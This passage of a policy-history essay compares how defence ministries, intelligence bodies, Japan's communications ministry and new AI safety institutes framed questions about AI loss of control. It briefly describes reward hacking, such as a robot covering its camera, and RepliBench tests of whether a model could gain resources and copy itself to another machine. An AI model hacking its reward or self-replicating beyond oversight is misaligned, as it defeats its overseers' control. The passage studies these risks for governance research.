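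However, a survey of AI companies and models would not have settled the probability of a catastrophe. Two AI researchers with the same list could have disagreed about it by a factor of a thousand, whereas astronomers with the same observations will calculate nearly the same chance of an asteroid impact. The companies could also have lobbied against the survey.

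## What defence and intelligence bodies asked about AI

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies owned part of AI policy before 2023, though no government had set up an office to survey advanced AI as NASA surveys asteroids. By April 2018, algorithms were helping to identify targets faster in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Security bodies prepare for attacks that may never come, so they might seem more likely than a business ministry to have asked about catastrophic AI risk.

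Their documents deal with three different questions:

- Will a military system fail, for example by firing at the wrong target?
- Will a rival country get ahead?
- Could AI in general, including a private company's model, escape human control?

"Loss of control" can refer to a faulty missile or to a runaway general AI, so the phrase alone doesn't show which risk a document is about.

### The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

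The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is a directive on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

The department wanted to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that operators did not intend to attack. It listed possible causes of failure, including coding errors, jamming, cyberattacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Testers had to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and repeat their tests after software changes, and operators needed a clear way to switch functions off. Three senior officials had to approve any weapon that would select human targets by itself, before formal development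 and again before use. The EU's 2021 proposal, by contrast, excluded purely military AI, and most of its duties applied to the sale or use of AI systems.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is vaguer than many officers thought. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who believed in 2021 that a person had to authorise every attack, and says he was mistaken.

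In the directive's main text, loss of control means loss "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who hijacks a drone. The section on testing omits those words, so it would also cover a weapon that stopped obeying anyone. The directive applies only to weapons and excludes systems for cyberspace operations, so it would not cover a program that copied itself to a rented server.

The phrase "loss of control" kept this military meaning. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, paired "loss of control of the system" with unintended engagements in its principles for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old directive two months after ChatGPT's release, and its stated aim was still to prevent unintended engagements.

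### The Pentagon's questions about general AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office put four questions about general AI to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government. The office asked because it wanted the technology. Its robots worked well in narrow, predictable settings but badly in uncertain ones, so it argued that the department had to develop the science behind general AI.

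In the last of its four questions, the office cited a 2015 open letter about the pitfalls of AI, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed. It asked whether people could trust such systems, and whether they could build in enough control to make sure the systems did what they wanted.

In its answer, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON wrote that methods for checking AI systems were immature, but that most computer scientists thought claims of "existential threats" were "at best uninformed". It saw no sign of a revolution in general AI and advised the department to keep its spending on the subject modest.

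JASON was more concerned about the reliability of neural networks, which learn millions of numerical settings from data. Nobody can know how such a network will respond to every possible input. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network then identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON thought such mistakes would probably be intolerable in military systems.

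The White House's science council had considered general AI a few months earlier and reached a similar conclusion. Since a defence office and a civilian one got similar answers to the same question, expert opinion at the time may have mattered more than which office owned AI policy. The comparison is imperfect evidence, though, because JASON's Pentagon sponsor was itself a research office and most of JASON's briefings came from academics.

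### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. Its early projects included predicting when helicopter parts would fail and helping crews map wildfires. In its AI strategy, which it summarised for the public in early 2019, the Pentagon warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI.

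The centre also coordinated work on five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. One called for the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaved in unintended ways. That ability would be useful against any kind of loss of control, but the principle applied only to the department's own AI.

There is no published sign that the centre studied general AI. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), which does research for the Pentagon, excluded it from an AI study, writing in its slides, "We will address: Narrow AI not General AI". The White House budget office made a similar choice for civilian regulators in 2020.

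### The National Security Commission and the intelligence forecasters

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Congress told the commission to consider how "to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. The commission also had to study the risks of military AI, including how its use might escalate conflicts.

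Its final report of March 2021 followed these instructions closely, and its main message was about rivalry. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* sums up the report's more than 700 pages in much the same way.

The commission gave one of its 16 chapters to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the commission expected unintended escalation because systems might fail, opposing systems might interact in unknown ways, people might misunderstand the machines, and faster fighting would leave less time to calm a crisis down. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* proposes rigorous testing, talks with competitors, international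 standards of practice and limits on specific uses. The commission also wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But it opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because it expected promises from Russia or China to be "empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

The commission wrote briefly about general AI. It said that more general systems might bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks, and that the United States should monitor progress and invest in keeping AI aligned with its goals and values. It doesn't appear to have assigned this work to any particular office.

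People who worried about catastrophic risk had a way to reach the commission, but not the British risk assessment. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two research groups urged the commission to give pandemics and other "non-traditional" security concerns more space in its final report.

*Global Trends 2040*, published by the US National Intelligence Council in March 2021, also listed "runaway AI" as a possible existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The Council writes forecasts for the government that look about 20 years ahead, and it has no AI programme to promote, so this fits the view that a body's remit shapes the questions it asks. But runaway AI was one item in a list, and the Council doesn't decide government policy.

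### Britain's Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) came closest to asking about catastrophic AI risk. The ministry promised to keep a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise", and to investigate them through war games and scenarios. It also promised that humans would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

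Most of the ministry's specific worries were about fighting. It expected some AI systems to malfunction, especially if armed forces cut safety standards in a rush to use them. It also warned that reducing human involvement in operations, "or even control over" them, could start spirals of violence. A diagram of levels of autonomy places general AI beneath the most independent systems, with no discussion of when it might arrive.

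Rivalry takes up more of the strategy. The ministry described Russian work on combat drones and warned that China's policy of combining civilian and military research could turn joint projects into military gains. It wanted "no 'race to the bottom'" on safety, but described its "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues and related policies did not impede legitimate development of AI. A defence ministry can therefore face the same conflict between promoting AI and overseeing it as a ministry responsible for economic growth.

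Nobody clearly owned the existential risks. The strategy states that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and the ministry offered to support two central science and technology bodies on the wider implications of AI. Its four immediate priorities were better data, a new Defence AI Centre, an approach to responsible use and technical road maps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) set out the approach to responsible use, which was to "design out" problems and test systems rigorously. In its response, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the ministry to hire AI safety specialists and set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence.

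### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017. It decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

The treaty confined the talks to weapons. Delegates could ask whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, or who is responsible if it kills the wrong person. The talks did not cover a company's experimental model unless somebody put it in a weapon. In 2019 the member states adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which is that measures under the treaty should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

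China's position paper of April 2018 described something close to a loss of control. It defined autonomous weapons partly as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to expand their abilities beyond what people expect. This narrow definition would have excluded almost every existing weapon, which China may have intended. Britain called the talks on these weapons central to its efforts on international standards, but thought existing humanitarian law was the best way to regulate new weapons.

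### Which remits produced which questions

| Body or document | Main task | Will a military system fail? | Will a rival get ahead? | Could AI in general escape control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2012 | Safe use of its own weapons | Main subject | Not discussed | Outside its scope |
| JASON study, 2017 | Advice on basic research | Discussed at length | Part of the background | Sponsor asked; JASON saw little cause for concern |
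| Joint AI centre, 2018 | Faster military use of AI | Testing and ethics | A reason for urgency | No published sign |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Keeping America's lead | One chapter on war risks | Main subject | Short passage |
| UK Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | Military advantage | Several passages | Major theme | Brief promise, no owner |
| UN talks, from 2014 | Limits on conventional weapons | Main subject | Affected countries' positions | Outside their scope |

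Bodies responsible for weapons asked about failure, while those meant to keep a country ahead were more concerned with rivals. None existed mainly to find out whether AI in general could escape control, and those that raised the question wrote little about it.

Britain allows the comparison proposed earlier between a defence ministry and economic ministries in the same government. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 and the defence strategy of June 2022 both promoted AI, but the defence ministry wrote far more about malfunctions, escalation and hostile states, which suggests that ownership mattered. Both strategies took catastrophic risk seriously but gave it only a sentence or two, and no published follow-up appeared before ChatGPT's release. The comparison is weaker because the defence ministry presented its strategy as part of the national one.

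### If a security agency had owned AI

A defence ministry given charge of AI policy in 2016 could have started work without waiting for a victim or a trade barrier, because military planners are used to preparing for wars that have never happened. It would also have had access to intelligence on foreign laboratories and experience in protecting secrets. That experience matters if a hostile state might steal a dangerous model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report for the claim that companies may be unable to prevent such thefts without government help.

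Nuclear weapons provide the best historical support for this idea. In 1968, in the middle of an arms race, the Pentagon required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, although no such explosion had ever happened. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, warned that several older designs were not safe enough, but the Air Force kept some of them in service for more than a decade. Replacing them would have been expensive and reduced readiness.

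One objection is that security agencies tend to turn a dangerous technology into a race. In November 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on security and trade with China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for general AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) notes that AI capabilities are doubling every four months and then discusses how AI has changed the battlefield. Both examples come after ChatGPT, so they are only indirect evidence of what a ministry would have done in 2016. Racing also doesn't always stop people from asking about catastrophe. Physicists on the original Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

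Secrecy is another drawback, because outside researchers can't correct a classified study and other ministries may never learn that it exists. Secrecy also makes the published record less reliable, since a defence ministry could have secretly studied loss of control of AI before 2023. A defence ministry in charge of AI policy might also have lost the cooperation of researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

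On the published evidence, a security agency would probably have paid attention earlier to stolen models, accidents and escalation between armed forces. There is little reason to think it would have asked whether a civilian company could control its own model, unless somebody had given it that task. It would have had suitable methods, though. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advise a simulated national security team during a crisis over general AI. A defence ministry could have run a similar exercise in 2016 without new legal powers.

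## Was ownership a cause or a symptom?

If ownership shaped what governments asked about AI, different owners should have asked different questions, officials should not have seriously pursued questions outside their remit, and a new task should have brought new questions even within the same ministry. The cases support the first and third predictions fairly well, but some officials did pursue questions outside their remit, most clearly in Japan.

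### One technology, several problems

In late November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, China's Cyberspace Administration treated a large language model as a source of content, so the company offering it had to label certain outputs and check what users typed. The EU's Council treated the model as a product and asked which company in the supply chain should be responsible for it. Canada's Treasury Board rules applied if a department used the model to help make decisions, such as whether to approve a visa. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would have applied only if somebody had built the model into a weapon.

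These differences could reflect national politics, so comparisons within one government are more useful. In 2021 three Chinese bodies under the same national plan asked about product quality, online content and researchers' conduct. Britain's defence ministry wrote much more about malfunctions and escalation than the digital and business departments had nine months earlier. The White House science office asked in 2016 what general AI might do, and the budget office asked in 2020 what regulation would cost. None of these comparisons is perfect, but the differences are all what we would expect if ownership shaped the questions.

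Differences between ministries can't explain why governments seldom asked about catastrophic AI risk, because almost every office that owned AI policy either ignored that risk or gave it a few sentences. If ownership explains the neglect, the reason must be that none of these offices had the risk as its job. The fact that economic ministries were in charge would not be enough to explain it.

### Did leaders choose a ministry that suited their view?

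Leaders who already saw AI as an economic opportunity may have given it to economic ministries for that reason. This seems to be roughly what happened in Britain, where ministers made AI part of their industrial strategy and then set up an office to carry out the resulting deal.

Japan is an even clearer case. On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told officials to produce, within the fiscal year, research targets and a plan for building industries around AI. In response, the government created its AI strategy council, centred on the communications, science and economy ministries. The council's priorities were productivity, health care and transport, along with information security. Abe had set the economic aim before the council existed, so a different group of ministries would probably have written a similar plan.

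The European Union fits this account less well. The Commission's digital department was funding AI research long before heads of government asked for a European approach to AI. Those leaders didn't need to pick a department to match their view, because this one already had the staff and contacts. In China, the science ministry probably led the drafting of the 2017 plan that increased its own influence, so it may have helped form the leaders' view of AI as well as benefiting from it.

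A shared view among leaders can explain what the ministries had in common, including their growth targets, but not easily why offices serving the same leaders asked different questions. On this evidence, the economic slant of early AI policy was more a cause of which ministries owned it than a result, while ownership affected which other questions officials added.

### Japan's communications ministry and controllability

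Seventeen days after Abe's order, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), one of the three ministries working on his industrial plan, asked other governments to discuss whether people could keep AI under control. MIC oversees telecoms, broadcasting and local government, so it was an unlikely place for this question to start.

At the G7 meeting in Takamatsu, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, handed out a one-page list of eight principles for AI developers, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The third was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The others covered transparency, help for users, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. According to The Japan Times (2016), she said the other ministers generally supported further discussion.

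Japan's government seems to have wanted more than discussion at first. A press report from before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers*, describes a plan for international rules with which developers "will have to comply". In October 2016 the ministry set up an advisory group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to draft guidelines. Its members were mainly academics and company executives, including people from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Fujitsu. After a public consultation that winter, the group made explicit that the guidelines would not be binding.

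The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) came out that July. The principle of controllability had been one line in 2016, but now it came with advice. Developers should:

- test a system before people start using it, for example in a laboratory or a secure, isolated computing environment
- look for *reward hacking*, in which a system formally achieves its goal but not what the developer wanted
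- look for unintended behaviour that might appear as the system goes on learning in use
- check whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could monitor it and then shut it down, disconnect it or repair it.

The ministry's advisory group cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that was already well known among researchers worried about advanced AI. *Concrete Problems* describes how a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might hack its reward by covering its camera. The advisers had therefore found the technical literature on the subject within about a year.

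The guidelines were mainly about narrow AI, but they defined AI software by its ability to change its own outputs or programs through learning or other methods, and a footnote explained that this could include general AI. *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), the draft annual report of the Conference toward AI Network Society, records that members had disagreed about the definition. Some wanted it to cover only AI with human-like autonomy, and others wanted only narrow AI without that autonomy. The group based the definition on learning because a system that changes itself may create risks its developer can't foresee.

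In the same report, the Japanese group cited the 2016 White House report and its conflicting estimates of when general AI might arrive. The White House council had seen little reason to change policy, but the Japanese group read the same evidence and kept future systems within its guidelines. That was easier in voluntary guidelines than in government policy, but it shows that expert opinion at the time left officials some choice.

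Individuals probably mattered here. One member of the group, Hiroshi Yamakawa, chaired a non-profit that was trying to build general AI modelled on the brain. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the ministry's symposium in March 2017. A ministry that invites such people will hear about controlling advanced AI, whatever its remit.

But the remit clearly influenced the result. The Conference toward AI Network Society's draft report described loss of control as a fault or an attack that makes one AI system hard to control and then disables the systems connected to it. A telecoms engineer might think about a network failure in the same way. An earlier panel had written 20 scenarios about robots and concluded that *local* losses of control needed prompt attention, a much narrower concern than a permanent loss of control over AI in general.

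The guidelines also applied only to AI that could connect to a network, and they excluded development in closed spaces such as secure laboratories. The group gave academic freedom and the smaller effect on society as reasons. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model in a secure laboratory without the guidelines applying. If the laboratory turned out not to be secure enough and the model escaped, it would be too late for advice about testing.

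### What became of the Japanese proposal

Some people in the Japanese AI industry thought the ministry was asking the wrong question. *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), a comment from the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks to a government panel on AI principles, calls general AI a hypothesis with no visible technical path. The company warned that discussions based on fiction could distract people from real risks. It was referring to a story by a team at the ministry about a family and its humanlike robot.

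The company also complained that the ministry's definition of AI was broad enough to cover Japanese typing software, which reorders its suggestions based on what the user has typed before. This was a fair criticism, because a developer will struggle to know how much testing is enough if the same guidelines cover a keyboard program and a superintelligence.

The ministry's next set of principles, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), was for people and businesses that use AI. Controllability was not one of its ten principles. Loss of control appeared only as an example of what might go wrong when users connect AI systems to one another. The change made some sense because users can't redesign a system's goals, but it left out the most developed part of the 2017 work.

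The proposal did more to bring about AI principles abroad than to shape their content. The ministry held a conference on AI with the OECD in Paris in October 2017 (Tsuchiya 2018). *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, by the computer scientist Ken Sakamura, credits the 2016 proposal with starting the discussions that led to the OECD and G20 principles of 2019. The order of events supports this account, although many other governments and experts contributed. None of the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI was about controllability. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways, which was close to what Japan had suggested in 2017.

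The principle had little visible effect on Japan's national strategy either. Ichikawa (2025) finds that Japan's 2022 strategy referred to AI governance far less than comparable strategies elsewhere did. In September 2023, 小倉 (2023), an official at the communications ministry, listed seven main risks of generative AI in *生成ＡＩ時代の安全なＡＩ利活用環境整備について*. The list included false information, cyberattacks and lost jobs, but still not loss of control.

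Some of the ministry's work has continued. In April 2024 it and the economy ministry merged the 2017 guidelines with two later sets, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). One of the ministry's AI panels still meets. Its members in November 2025 included Koichi Takahashi, who helped write the 2017 guidelines and now also heads the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese organisation (MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2025)). The G7 digital ministers have moved on to other subjects, and MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists texts on AI openness and children's safety online.

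### Did officials follow up questions outside their remit?

Japan passes the earlier test of serious follow-up. The 2017 guidelines went well beyond the 2016 list, and they appeared more than five years before ChatGPT. Three other early attempts did less well:

| Who raised the control of advanced AI | What followed within about two years | Did it pass the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's communications ministry, 2016 | Detailed advice for developers in 2017 | Yes |
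| The European Commission's expert group, 2018 | A shorter passage in 2019, with nobody named to act on it | No |
| British ministers, in the 2021 AI strategy | A funded taskforce in April 2023 | Yes, but only after ChatGPT |
| Experts under China's science ministry, 2021 | Ethics-review rules in 2023 that covered some highly autonomous systems | Partly, and only after ChatGPT |

The Chinese rules required a second review by experts before research could begin on highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. The ministry had been working on such reviews since 2021, so ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can't fully explain the rules. But the rules had no specific provisions on keeping control of general AI.

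Japan's case still counts, even though networks were the communications ministry's business. That responsibility explains why its officials worried about failures spreading between systems, but not why they discussed reward hacking or included general AI. Few people would have predicted either in 2015 from a description of the ministry's duties. China's Cyberspace Administration also followed up a question far from its main work, on the pay and rest of delivery workers.

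The prediction is therefore false if it means that officials never pursue such questions. It could still be true that they can pursue them but tend to reshape them to fit the office's usual work, then drop them when the next task arrives. This weaker version describes Japan well, but it is much harder to disprove because there is nearly always a next task.

### New tasks in old ministries

Since 2023 several governments have created bodies to study severe risks from advanced AI. They could have put these bodies under emergency planners or set up independent agencies, but mostly they used the same kinds of ministry that had owned AI before:

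| Body | Where it is | Original task | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Science and technology department | Test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study loss of control | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security |
| US AI Safety Institute, announced November 2023 | NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency | Develop tests and guidance for the safety of advanced AI | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
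| EU AI Office, early 2024 | DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models and support European AI | Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation department | Research the risks of advanced AI | Canada appointed a minister for AI in May 2025 |

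The best comparison is DG CONNECT, which in 2021 drafted an AI law with no duties aimed at the risk of losing control of advanced models. By July 2025 its AI Office had overseen a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the final law. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter have to assess four severe risks, including loss of control. In those four years the department had gained a legal duty, an AI safety unit and technical staff, but it was no less responsible for European competitiveness.

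The British institute comes closest to the strongest evidence described earlier, which is new staff asking questions their ministers hadn't thought of. Ministers wanted to know whether people might lose control of AI. In April 2025 the institute's researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides one version of this worry into smaller questions, such as whether a model could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to another machine and keep running there. Ministers probably wouldn't have asked for such detailed tests, but they had already named the general subject, so the researchers were extending the question more than discovering it.

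In the United States, the same agency was given a different task. The Commerce Department's institute began with a broad interest in AI safety. When the department renamed it in June 2025, it told the staff to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A standards agency can evidently ask quite different questions under different instructions, although the change of president makes it hard to say how much the instructions alone mattered.

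Canada's experience shows that a minister for AI can ask much the same questions as an industry minister when severe risk is not the minister's main task. Evan Solomon became the country's first AI minister in May 2025. In his first speech in the post, he said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation and would try to make sure that the economy benefited from AI. The safety institute remained in the innovation department, with its own budget and purpose.

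The newest American arrangement puts a security official in charge. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". If the home institution matters most, the force should focus mostly on foreign rivals, stolen models and cyberattacks. Its questions will instead depend on the president's instructions and whom it hires if the task matters most. The force is only a few days old, so it isn't yet evidence for either view.

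### Does the task matter more than the ministry?

A body's mandate and staff seem to have mattered more than its ministry, at least for catastrophic AI risk. Bodies in science, digital and commerce departments began to study loss of control once governments told them to and hired people who knew how. The ministry still has some influence. The EU AI Office both enforces rules against European developers and tries to help them succeed, so it has a version of the dual mandate described earlier.

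The order of events makes it harder to argue that ownership was a cause. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the new bodies came after that. Government leaders had begun to worry before they assigned these bodies their tasks, so the tasks were partly a symptom of the leaders' change of mind.

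But worry among leaders was not enough. In 2021 British ministers gave the Office for AI a role in assessing long-term risk, with no sign of extra staff or money, and it published no assessment before ChatGPT's release. A formal task was not enough either, since American agencies ignored many of the AI duties that presidents and Congress had given them. In 2023 governments began to combine a task with a budget and specialists, starting with Britain's £100 million taskforce.

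Most likely, alarm led governments to fund tasks, and the funded tasks led to detailed questions. If this is right, ownership was a cause, but it came late in the sequence. If a government had funded a small team in 2017, officials could probably have done some of the work on tests several years earlier. It is less clear that any leader would have agreed to pay for the team then.

### Evidence that could separate the rival explanations

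Perhaps officials neglected catastrophic AI risk because most of the experts they consulted thought it remote. One could test this by looking for meetings at which an office considered the risk, heard the experts and decided against further work. It would also help to know who chose the experts, because a ministry that invites only sceptics will get sceptical advice. Japan's panel, by contrast, had members who took general AI seriously.

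Low public concern could also have kept the subject off the agenda. If that was the main reason, offices with very different remits should have started work soon after public concern rose, and countries with more worried citizens should have started earlier. Polls repeated in the same countries before and after 2023 could test the timing. Japan's 2016 proposal counts slightly against this explanation, since Takaichi made it when there was no great public alarm about AI.

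Or officials may have had too few usable policy tools, because nobody knew how to test an AI system for loss of control. If so, records should show officials asking for a method and giving up when they couldn't find one. The British government funded its taskforce in 2023 while such tests were still primitive, and the staff developed better ones. This suggests that a lack of tools need not have stopped an earlier government that wanted them, although the models of 2017 would have given its researchers much less to test.

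Under all three explanations, officials in any ministry would have behaved in much the same way. Evidence that ownership was a cause would look more like the invented memo of 2019, in which one office accepts that the risk deserves study and then looks for another office to do it. Published strategies rarely record such exchanges. British departments normally transfer their permanent records to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may be able to read those on the 2021 strategy in the early 2040s.
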